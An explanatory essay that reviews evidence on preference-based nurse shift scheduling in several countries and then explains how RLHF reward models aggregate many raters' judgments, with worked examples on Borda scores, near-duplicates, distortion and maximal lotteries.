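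Holton and colleagues heard similar complaints. One nurse without children had worked every Saturday and Sunday for two months and said people like her "get pushed to the end of the queue". But a midwife who needed childcare said she got none of her requests in some months. So parents can have trouble getting the shifts they need even on wards where colleagues think parents get special treatment. About 62% of the staff surveyed had commitments that affected when they could work. Most of these commitments involved caring for children or others, but some involved sport, religion or community activities.

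Deciding by need doesn't have to favour parents, because somebody without children may have the stronger reason for wanting a particular day. It becomes unfair when a planner treats having children as proof of need and never asks anyone else about their needs. Uhde and colleagues speculate that discussing needs openly might reduce this bias.

Counting free weekends would provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reasons. If a nurse keeps losing to colleagues with children, the totals will show it. The ward then has to decide how far she can fall behind before equality overrides need. The 18 conflicts can't settle this, because they included no counts, only the description "almost no weekends off recently". Participants might accept Ana's wedding as a reason for Ruth to work one more Saturday, but not a tenth in a row.

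## Are workers better off when software takes their preferences into account?

Researchers have judged scheduling software by whether it grants more requests, whether staff are more satisfied, and whether they are healthier or absent less often. Granting requests doesn't guarantee satisfaction or good health. Suppose Ruth asks for a late shift on Thursday and an early one on Friday so that her weekend starts sooner. If she gets both, she may be delighted, but she has only about eight hours between the shifts to travel home, eat and sleep.

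### Requests granted in Toronto

The Toronto tool, which fills as many shifts as it can before it considers preferences, had three pilots in a 391-bed care home between December 2019 and April 2020. Anderson and colleagues report that, on average, nurses had given their top score to more than 94% of the shifts the tool assigned them. The pilots covered 83 to 90 nurses, but those counts include full-timers, whose shifts were already fixed. The part-timers were in pools of 3 to 12.

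Whether 94% is impressive depends on how many shifts the nurses gave the top score. Say Ana is available for 40 shifts and gives 36 of them the top score. If the roster ignored her preferences, about 90% of her assigned shifts would still have the top score, so 94% would be a gain of only four percentage points. If she gave all 40 the top score, any roster would reach 100%.

At first, the nurses gave most shifts the top score. Anderson and colleagues then assured them that they wouldn't lose shifts by giving low scores, but don't report how the scores changed, or what percentage of top-scored shifts a roster made without preferences would have reached. In the first pilot, some forms arrived so late that managers had to use old availability records with no scores. The pool with only 54% top-scored shifts may be more informative than the pools with 100%, because its nurses had clearly distinguished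 between shifts. All their other shifts had the second-highest score, 2.

The city also hoped to reduce absence. In 2016, more than 12.5% of assigned shifts weren't worked as scheduled, for reasons that included sick leave and holidays. Managers suspected that part-timers' unpredictable schedules were partly to blame. But the city didn't collect absence data systematically, so nobody could test whether the tool reduced absence. The last pilot began on 11 March 2020, and the pandemic would have made its absence figures hard to interpret anyway.

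Anderson and colleagues don't report a survey of the nurses' satisfaction either. The feedback they describe came from managers, scheduling clerks and administrators, who were pleased that most schedules now took 15 minutes to make instead of up to tens of hours. The time saved mainly benefits the people who make the rosters.

### Satisfaction in Taiwan

In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 156 nurses in eight departments of a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The hospital made its rosters by hand from January to June 2023 and with new software from July to December.

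| Measure | By hand | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Shift preferences satisfied | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Spread of workload (coefficient of variation) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Nurses' satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Nurses' rating of fairness, from 1 to 5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Hours of scheduling work a month | 32 | 6 |

If the nurses averaged 20 shifts a month, halving the spread would mean their totals typically differed from that average by 1.8 shifts instead of 3.6.

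A rise of 1.2 points in satisfaction is large, but the study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. As part of the project, nurses also got an hour's training, a committee began to monitor fairness, and the software explained its assignments using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each factor, such as recent overtime, contributed to a prediction. Nurses who looked at these explanations more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. Better rosters, better explanations or both could have raised satisfaction.

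The fall in the spread of nurses' workloads shows that the optimiser worked as designed, but it does not show that nurses benefited. The optimiser minimised a weighted sum, with the largest weight (0.30) on the coefficient of variation of the nurses' monthly shifts, and the researchers then judged the rosters by a very similar measure.

Four nurse managers and two specialists in hospital information systems chose the weights. They put 0.25 on shift preferences and divided the rest between the mix of experience on each shift, labour rules and staffing levels. Shia and colleagues later reran the software with other weights. Raising the weight on even workloads from 0.30 to 0.40 cut the share of preferences granted from 84.6% to 79.3%. Raising the weight on preferences from 0.25 to 0.35 increased that share to 89.1%, but also increased the spread of workload from 0.09 to 0.12. The six people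 who chose the weights therefore decided how many preferences the 156 nurses would give up for a more even workload. Only one of the 13 members of the committee that monitored fairness was an elected representative of the nurses.

The evidence that the software treated new nurses more fairly also has a problem. Nurses with less than three years' experience made up 27% of the staff. The paper reports that their share of night shifts fell from 42.1% to 27.4%, with similar falls for weekend, overtime and consecutive night shifts. But it gives the same count of shifts worked by these nurses in all four categories, 69 before the change and 49 after it. Four separate counts are unlikely to match both times.

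The totals don't make sense either. The table lists 164 night shifts for the first six months, but eight departments with just one nurse each on duty at night would need more than 1,400. It also lists 190 consecutive night shifts in the same period, more than the total. The figures may count something else, but as printed they can't support the paper's claim that the software completely eliminated bias against new nurses.

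If the percentages are right, the share of night shifts worked by more experienced nurses rose from 58% to 73%. Some of them may have lost an advantage they thought they had earned, although the paper says nurses at every level of experience had more of their preferences met. In interviews, 11 of 24 nurses described some remaining tension when the software put fairness ahead of their strong wishes. The researchers were worried about burnout and resignations, but they don't report whether the software affected either of these, or nurses' health or absence.

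### Health and absence in Finland

In the main Finnish studies, staff use software to enter the shifts they want into a shared plan, following rules agreed on the ward, such as a minimum number of night shifts. They can see who else is working and negotiate changes, and the head nurse approves the final roster for each three-week period. On other wards, the head nurse draws up the roster herself. Because the software doesn't optimise anything, the studies test whether having a say helps, not whether an algorithm finds better rosters.

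*The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* (Shiri, Karhula and colleagues, 2021) compared 881 users of the software with 1,144 non-users over two years. Hospitals had chosen which wards would use the software, so the groups differed from the start. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each person's chance of being a user from 43 characteristics, including age, shift pattern and earlier health. They then gave extra weight to people in each group who resembled those in the other.

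The percentages in the table are raw figures, but the risk ratios are weighted. A ratio of 0.34 means users had about a third of the non-users' risk, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome after two years | Users | Non-users | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low control over shifts | 11% | 28% | 0.34 (0.25–0.46) |
| Six hours' sleep or less | 11% | 14% | 0.70 (0.52–0.95) |
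| Poor work ability | 11% | 14% | 0.74 (0.55–0.99) |
| Psychological distress | 33% | 34% | 0.83 (0.66–1.05) |
| Poor self-rated health | 4% | 4% | 0.88 (0.51–1.52) |
| Work-life conflict | 51% | 49% | 1.03 (0.87–1.23) |

The clearest result is that workers felt more control over their shifts, which is also the least surprising because they entered the shifts themselves. The results for sleep and work ability (how well people feel able to do their job) are less certain. Both intervals end just below 1, and testing six outcomes made it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

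The study found no significant effect on distress, self-rated health or work-life conflict, but this doesn't rule out a benefit. The interval for distress includes a fall of about a third, and only 88 people rated their health as poor, too few to detect much. The result for work-life conflict is more discouraging. We would expect choosing shifts to help most there, yet slightly more users than non-users said that work often took too much time or energy from their family or life.

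The weighting didn't remove all the differences between the groups. After weighting, 16% of users had reported low control at the start, compared with 21% of non-users, and users were more likely to work nights. The 402 people whom the researchers excluded for missing outcomes were all non-users and made up about a quarter of that group. The study understates the benefit of the software if these people were doing worse than the other non-users, and overstates it if they were doing better.

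The evidence on sickness absence comes from payroll records, so it doesn't depend on how people rate their own health. Turunen, Karhula and colleagues (2022), in *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics*, followed 16,488 hospital employees from 2015 to 2019, 6,143 of whom started using the software. For each group that started using it, they compared the change in absence with the change over the same years among people who hadn't started.

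Users took 0.2 more days of short absence (lasting one to three days) in the second year after the software was introduced, and 0.8 more in the third. Before that, they had averaged about four such days a year. The third-year figure comes only from the 1,847 people who started in 2017, so it may not apply to everyone. Averaged over all users and years, the increase was 0.2 days, or 6%, and Turunen and colleagues call the effect negligible.

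By the third year, users' weekend work had also risen by 4.0 percentage points, and their weeks of over 48 hours and shifts of over 12 hours by 0.8 points each. The rules didn't allow planned overtime, so staff may have been packing their hours together to get longer breaks. Härmä, Kecklund and Tucker (2024), in *Working hours and health*, suggest that such choices might explain why more control has done so little for well-being. This is plausible, but this study can't confirm it. Most of the changes in hours were small, and the absence estimates already adjust for hours worked.

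Some staff used a second tool that warned them about unhealthy shift combinations. Their short absences rose by 0.5 days in the third year instead of 0.8, and the average increase over all years was too small to distinguish from zero. Using this tool was voluntary, and people counted as users only once they had changed a shift on its advice, so they may have been more careful about their health to begin with.

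These results seem to contradict an earlier study from the same research group, *The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software on sickness absence* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2020), which found that absence fell on wards that adopted the software. That study used ward averages, which can change when staff leave or join. Suppose nine nurses on a ward each miss three days a year and a tenth misses 13, for an average of four. If the tenth leaves and her replacement misses three days, the average falls to three, although nobody's health has improved. The later study avoided this problem by following the same people for five years, but that excluded everyone who quit. If the software persuaded some unhappy nurses to stay, or drove others away, its results would not show that effect.

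### Trials of self-rostering

It is hard to find randomised trials of self-scheduling, in which chance decides which wards let staff choose their shifts, so that the groups should differ only by luck at the start. *Flexible working conditions and their effects on employee health and wellbeing*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered studies up to July 2009. Randomised trials were eligible, but the four studies of self-scheduling it found were all controlled before-and-after studies, which compare changes in groups that weren't formed at random. All four reported some improvement, in outcomes such as tiredness, sleep or support from colleagues, and none reported harm. The reviewers urged caution because the studies were short, relied largely on people's own reports and may have compared groups that were different to begin with.

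Later reviews reach similar conclusions. *The impact of electronic and self-rostering systems on healthcare organisations* describes the effects as mostly positive but calls for more randomised trials. *What is the impact of self-scheduling on the patient, employee and organisation?* notes that self-scheduling seems to succeed in some organisations but not in others.

*Implementation of self-rostering (the PRIO-project)* (2012) describes a Danish project in which some of 28 workplaces introduced one of three self-rostering schemes and the rest served as a comparison group. *Self-rostering and psychosocial work factors*, by Hansen, Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues, describes its 12-month study of 28 workplaces as quasi-experimental, meaning that it wasn't randomised.

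- **Scheme A** let staff specify when they wanted to start and how long they wanted to work, to the nearest 15 minutes. The odds of working short shifts and of working long shifts both rose almost fivefold. Staff needed less time to recover from work.
- **Scheme B** let staff choose from a set of predefined shifts. They needed less recovery, slept better, and had fewer physical symptoms and less mental distress.
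- **Scheme C** also offered predefined shifts but had no effect on recovery or health.

Staff gained more control under scheme A than under scheme B, but the health benefits were clearer under B, so more control didn't necessarily mean better health. Schemes B and C offered similar choices but had different results, which suggests that the workplace matters too. In *Self-rostering*, a presentation on the project, Albertsen (2023) says it was crucial whether an employer introduced the scheme to give staff more influence or to serve the organisation. With only 28 workplaces, it is hard to separate a scheme's effect from that of the workplaces that adopted it.

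Another Danish study, *Influence on working hours among shift workers and effects on sleep quality* (Garde, Nabe-Nielsen and Aust, 2011), grouped 391 employees by how much their workplaces had done to give them more influence over their working hours, with self-rostering as the highest level. According to Shiri and colleagues, the study didn't confirm that sleep quality improved.

### Control over the process or a better roster?

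Workers' recovery and health improved in the Danish self-rostering project, but changes in their working hours couldn't statistically explain the improvements. If self-rostering helped mainly by giving people better shifts, those changes should have explained most of the benefit. It may have helped because people value having a say.

This favours control over the process as the explanation, but the measures of working hours cover only how long and when people worked, not whether the shifts suited them. If Ana gets the Saturday of her friend's wedding off instead of the one after it, her hours look almost the same in the payroll records, but the roster is much better for her. So the Danish result counts against the idea that healthier hours explain the benefit, but it doesn't show whether people felt better because they had a say or because they got the days they wanted.

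A recent Swedish survey has the same difficulty. In *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling*, Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren (2026) surveyed 248 staff at two hospitals that used a collaborative form of self-scheduling, and compared their answers with their recorded hours. Those who reported more support and personal influence were more satisfied with their hours and thought less often about leaving. But the score for support and influence included agreement with the statement "My schedule wishes are met to a large extent", so it combined the process with its result. All the answers also came from a single survey, so the link could arise because contented staff see their managers as more supportive. Only 29% of those invited completed the survey.

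How staff and managers handled scheduling had little connection with how healthy the recorded hours were, and one of the few links that Tucker and colleagues report is doubtful. They say that staff who got warnings about bad schedules were less likely to work shifts of 12 hours or more, but in their table the staff who worked such shifts had a higher average score for warnings.

The best evidence that the roster itself matters comes from a randomised trial that changed schedules without giving staff more choice. In *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence*, Djupedal, Harris and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 66 units of a Norwegian hospital either to keep their usual schedules or to reduce how often staff had less than 11 hours between shifts. Among 811 people working at least 80% of full-time hours, the average number of these short rests over six months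 fell from 18.0 to 9.1 in the units that changed their schedules, and from 18.3 to 17.5 in the others.

Sickness absence rose in both groups, but much less where staff had more rest. Over five months, it went from 3.9 to 4.5 days per person in the units that changed and from 2.6 to 5.4 in the others. Absence therefore grew by factors of about 1.15 and 2.08, and the trial's main result is the ratio of the two, 0.56. Part of this contrast comes from the unequal starting points. During the trial, the difference was only 4.5 days against 5.4. Djupedal and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for earlier absence, but the true effect may well be smaller than this ratio implies.

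Staff on the new schedules had less absence and were also less likely to report more sleep problems. Yet their odds of finding the schedule more unfavourable were about twice those of the other group, and their odds of reporting less flexibility to swap shifts were about two and a half times as high. Staff on the new schedules were less satisfied in these ways even though the trial left out units where the manager or many of the staff strongly opposed taking part.

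For sleep and absence, the roster itself probably matters more than having a say in it, because both outcomes improved in a randomised trial that changed the roster without giving staff more choice. Having a say seems to matter more for satisfaction and perhaps for whether people stay, but the evidence for this is weaker, and it is often unclear whether the benefit comes from having influence or from getting the shifts people want. The Finnish studies show that software can greatly increase people's sense of control without much change in their well-being.

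A ward can combine the two by making adequate rest a hard constraint and letting staff choose among the rosters that remain. The Toronto tool already has an 11-hour rule, and Finland has guaranteed 11 hours' rest to people who work irregular shifts since 2020. The University of Jyväskylä's *The harmful aspects of shift work can be prevented through shift planning* reports that the Finnish law slowed the rise in sickness absence among these workers.

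Under such a rule, Ruth couldn't work a late shift followed by an early one, even if she wanted a longer weekend more than a good night's sleep. Djupedal and colleagues argue against a complete ban for this reason. They also cite observational research in which sickness absence was lower with up to four short rests a month and higher with five or more. A ward could instead limit how many short rests each nurse may have and let her decide when to use them, as long as the planner can't use them to fill gaps in the roster.

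## How does training a language model combine the judgments of many people?

A planner who sets the weights in scheduling software can see that she is trading one person's wishes against another's. When a company trains a language model on many people's judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a statistical formula determines the trade-off, and nobody has to decide in advance whose view should prevail.

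### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. The company then takes three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company usually keeps no record of who judged which pair.
2. The company trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score, called its reward. Answers that raters pick should get higher rewards than the ones they reject.
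3. The company trains the original model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Raters can judge only a tiny share of the answers a model might write, so the reward model scores answers that nobody has compared.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which links the rewards r(y) and r(z) of two answers to the chance that a rater picks y:

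P(y beats z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all the comparisons.

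The formula has no term for who is judging, so if 60% of raters prefer y, the fit treats all the raters as one person who picks y 60% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call this invented person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

In the ideal case, the third step multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number s sets how strongly the rewards change the model. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.3. If s is 1, the model gives the higher-reward answer 57% of the time, and if s is 10, 95% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can magnify small errors in the rewards this way.

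### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

An answer's Borda score is how often raters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over all the raters. If the reward model is free to score each answer separately, its fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for the kind of preference learning RLHF uses. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper on tournament results.

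Suppose five raters judge three answers to one prompt. Three of them rank the answers a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. Only differences between rewards matter, so the table sets the reward of c to 0.

| Answer | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

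Most raters prefer answer a to each of the other two answers, yet b has the highest Borda score and the highest reward. According to the fitted rewards, b should beat a 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters prefer b to a. The two rewards differ by about 0.3, so strong training would make the model give b nearly every time.

To see why the order has to match, suppose we raise the reward of one answer slightly. This makes the raters' choices look more likely if the answer wins more often than its reward predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. At the best fit, no such change helps. Every answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, therefore equals its actual one, which is its Borda score:

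Borda(y) = average over z of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, every answer is compared with the same set of answers. The right-hand side is then larger for an answer with a higher reward, so answers with higher rewards always have higher Borda scores.

The proof assumes that there are enough comparisons to know every percentage in the table and that the pairs are drawn at random from the answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

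Choosing b could be reasonable, since every rater ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank a last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

Answer b wins only because c is among the answers, which is harder to defend because all five raters think c is worse than b. Without c, a would get the higher reward, since three of the five raters prefer it to b. This breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people order those two.

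Routine data cleaning can change the voting rule, and therefore the winner, perhaps without the person doing it realising. When several raters judge the same pair of answers, many companies keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none, so a comes top.

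### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores also depend on how many versions of each answer the raters see. Suppose the data contains b in four slightly different wordings, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Answer a still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each version of b wins 40% of the time against a, 50% against each of the other three versions and 100% against c, for an average of 58%. Answer a now ranks first, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

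Language models often produce the same few ideas in many wordings, so this could easily happen by accident. Software can merge exact copies before training, but deciding when two different wordings express the same answer is harder.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust if adding an answer very close to an existing one barely changes any of the rewards. They prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense, even when the data gives the exact share of raters who prefer each answer in every pair.

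Their remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data. Software first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of possible answers. An answer's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one illustration, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is added right beside the last one, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, while the others have 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with five raters, b would rank first again if its four versions shared the weight of a single answer.

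This works only if people feel much the same about answers that are close together in the embedding. "You can take this with alcohol" and "You can't take this with alcohol" differ by one word. If the embedding puts them side by side, the method will treat a dangerous answer as a copy of a safe one. Someone also has to choose the space that the weights divide up.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward at first, but adding near-duplicate answers moved art to the top. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times. Procaccia and colleagues say the test doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

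### When the rewards reverse a unanimous preference

If everybody prefers answer A to answer B, A always has the higher Borda score, because anyone who prefers B to a third answer must also prefer A to that answer. Real reward models can fail to give A the higher reward because they calculate rewards from features of the answers, so changing one answer's reward also changes others.

Suppose a simple reward model scores each answer by adding up two features, detail and accuracy, with a fixed weight for each. Four of five raters mostly want more detail and rank the answers W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. The fifth mostly wants less detail and ranks them Y, Z, X, W. All five prefer the more accurate of two equally detailed answers, so they all prefer Y to Z, which is just as detailed but less accurate.

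| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 | 1.78 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Y | 0 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula gives Z a higher reward than Y. It puts a weight of 0.79 on detail and −0.58 on accuracy, as though raters disliked accurate answers.

The negative weight on accuracy corrects the reward for detail. A more detailed answer beats a less detailed one 80% of the time, whether the gap is 1 point or 3, so a fixed reward for each point of detail would put W too far ahead. W is also by far the most accurate answer, so the negative weight lowers its reward. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order hardly affects the fit.

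Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when a reward model adds up fixed features in this way, every formula in a broad family, including Bradley-Terry, produces such a reversal for some set of answers and raters. This can happen even if the company knows every rater's complete ranking. The rewards can also contradict the majority when its preferences form a consistent ranking that the reward model could have matched.

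Ge and colleagues show that a rule for these reward models must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference if it relies only on which answer wins each majority contest. But they find another rule that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that reduces both kinds of violation compared with Bradley-Terry, but leaves an efficient method for large numbers of answers to future work.

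It is hard to know how often real training reverses a unanimous preference. People rarely agree completely, and companies often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the result to richer reward models, so more flexibility doesn't automatically remove the problem. The reward model needs some restriction in any case, because one that scored each answer separately would have no basis for scoring a new one.

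### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

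More raters wouldn't fix this. Suppose 10% of raters favour answer y by 10 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the other 90% favour z by 0.22 points. The first group almost always picks y and the second picks it 44% of the time, so y wins half of all comparisons. Averaged over all raters, y leads by 0.8 points. If 10% instead favoured z by 10 points and 90% favoured y by 0.22, y would still win half the comparisons but would trail by 0.8 points on average. The company would see the same data in both cases.

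Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two raters, two answers and unlimited comparisons, no method can guarantee rewards within any fixed distance of the raters' average. A company can still hope to choose an answer that does fairly well on average, and Gölz and colleagues calculate how well.

They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and define a method's distortion as:

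distortion = highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the method, in the worst case

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means users may get only a quarter of the average utility they could have had. Each rater chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry formula, where the number β sets how reliably she picks the answer she likes better. At β = 5, she picks it 99% of the time when the utilities differ by 1 and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

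If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)). This bound is about 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β ÷ 2 when β is large.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. At β = 5, the minority's strong preferences exactly offset the majority's weak ones, so every comparison comes out 50–50. The special answer's average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other, but the data can't be used to identify it. With many answers to choose from, a guess will almost always miss it.

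Distortion is a ratio, so it can look alarming even when the average loss is small. In this example, the company loses only 0.015 points of average utility on a scale from 0 to 1, but the affected users lose everything they cared about.

If RLHF has no penalty for changing the model, it picks the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the limit above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable level. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena, the website where people compare anonymous answers, has ranked models with the same formula, so its top model may not be the most useful one on average.

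RLHF can do far worse when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose nearly everyone values answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. One user in 5,000 instead values b at 1 and the other two at 0. At β = 10, b beats c in about 25 of 100,000 comparisons, because of the few users who value b, while a beats c in about 22. If almost all the comparisons involve c, b gets a higher reward than a, even though nearly everyone prefers a.

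This matters when the original model almost never writes c, because the penalty for changing the model then prevents training from leading it to write c. Training instead shifts the model from a to b, and the average utility is 0.0002 instead of 0.1, or 500 times lower. In the worst case, this kind of loss grows exponentially with β.

The loss depends on a strange mismatch in which raters spend nearly all their time judging an answer that the model hardly ever writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. If the comparisons come from the same mix of answers as the original model writes, the distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. They describe the loss from a mismatch as fairly moderate unless the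 mismatch is extreme. That is a good reason for companies to collect comparisons of answers their current model writes, and to be careful with data left over from other models.

### How much to ask each rater

So far the aim has been a high average. A company might also want to avoid answers that some people love and others hate. Nash welfare and the maximin rule both disfavor such answers.

One comparison per rater isn't enough to pursue such a goal. Suppose half the users in one population want detailed answers and half want brief ones, and nobody cares whether the tone is formal. In another population, half want a formal tone and half a casual one, and nobody cares about the level of detail. Every comparison comes out 50–50 in both populations, even though an egalitarian company would choose a medium level of detail for the first and a neutral tone for the second.

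Asking each rater two questions can separate the two populations:

1. Do you prefer a detailed, formal answer or a brief, casual one?
2. Do you prefer a detailed, casual answer or a brief, formal one?

If people are divided over detail, each rater picks the detailed answer both times or the brief answer both times. If they are divided over tone, each rater picks one detailed answer and one brief one. Either way, each question splits the population 50–50, so the company can tell which division exists only if it records which two answers came from the same person.

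Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turn this idea into general results:

- One comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility.
- One comparison is not enough to measure how widely utilities vary, but two are. A company could then maximise the average minus a penalty for the spread.
- In principle, two comparisons per rater reveal the full distribution of preferences, so the company could pursue any goal based on it.
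- A single comparison also reveals it if the rater says whether her preference is strong, meaning that it exceeds a threshold that is the same for everyone.

The first result is compatible with the limit on distortion because it rests on stronger assumptions. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and that the weights have the same overall magnitude for everyone. This rules out the case where 2.5% of users have strong feelings and the majority is indifferent. In effect, the model assumes a way to compare one person's scores with another's.

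The company must also be able to produce pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features. It can then draw these differences at random and ask each rater about one. A rater is more likely to accept a difference that points the same way as her preferences. If the company averages all the differences, counting rejected ones as zero, the result points the same way as the average rater's preferences. The number of raters needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many raters.

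Learning the whole distribution from two comparisons per person is much less practical. Averages and spreads are manageable, but finer details, such as whether a few people are far worse off than the rest, need more data. For the next level of detail, the number of raters that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of features if each rater makes three comparisons. If each makes only two, the number in the paper's guarantee grows with the eleventh power, so a company would do better to ask each person a few more questions.

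Other kinds of feedback may help too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in such data comes from lasting differences between people or from raters who had no clear preference but were forced to choose. A "no preference" option would help distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues cite work on best-of-three choices and on response times, which may reveal how strongly raters feel.

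Companies can also keep some of the disagreement in the rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Some raters in their dataset had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, but the training data didn't label which was which. The ranges were wide where the two aims conflicted. Scoring answers more cautiously when the range was wide made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The method still has to fill some gaps with assumptions, because there are limits to what comparisons can reveal.

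### Choosing answers by lottery

A company can work directly with the share of raters who prefer one answer to another, for every pair of answers, instead of giving each answer a reward. It can use these shares to find a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the answers that no other set can beat. If we draw one answer using the maximal lottery and one using any other set of probabilities, raters will on average prefer the first at least half the time.

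In the example with five raters, a beats both other answers, so the maximal lottery always picks a. Now suppose one of the three raters who put a first moves c to the top of her ranking. Two raters then rank the answers a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, a, b. Raters prefer a to b by three to two, b to c by four to one, and c to a by three to two. Every answer now loses to another, in a cycle like the one Condorcet described.

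The maximal lottery picks a 60% of the time, and b and c 20% of the time each. Suppose a rival always picks b. When the lottery picks a, it wins by 20 percentage points. When it picks c, it loses by 60, and when it picks b, it ties. The average gain (60% × 20) equals the average loss (20% × 60), so they cancel out. The same happens against a rival that always picks a or always picks c. RLHF would still favour b, because the Borda scores are 0.5 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.4 for c.

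Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. The company trains a preference model to predict, for any two answers, what share of people would prefer the first. It then trains the language model against versions of itself. The goal is a model whose answers people would prefer to any other model's at least half the time. As in RLHF, a penalty usually keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

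Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the lowest level any method can guarantee with one comparison per rater. At β = 5, users get at least 39% of the highest achievable average utility. This holds however the company samples the comparisons and however close the model has to stay to the original. The proof uses the fact that people prefer the trained model's answers at least half the time to those of any permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. A model couldn't win that often against that rival if its own average utility were too far below the rival's.

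The method has several drawbacks. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, which seems fine for gift ideas but less so for advice about a legal deadline. The lottery also ignores who is asking, so someone who hates answer a will still get it 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that in open-ended use, training only approaches the ideal result through repeated play. They add that near-copies of an answer can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies don't.

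The guarantee also covers only the average. When a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, Nash learning always gives that answer, even if a large minority strongly objects. In the original example, two of the five raters would always get the answer they ranked last, while RLHF would give everyone their first or second choice. A company that wants to avoid very unhappy users may therefore prefer the Borda result, although it can't tell from the rankings how unhappy anyone would be.

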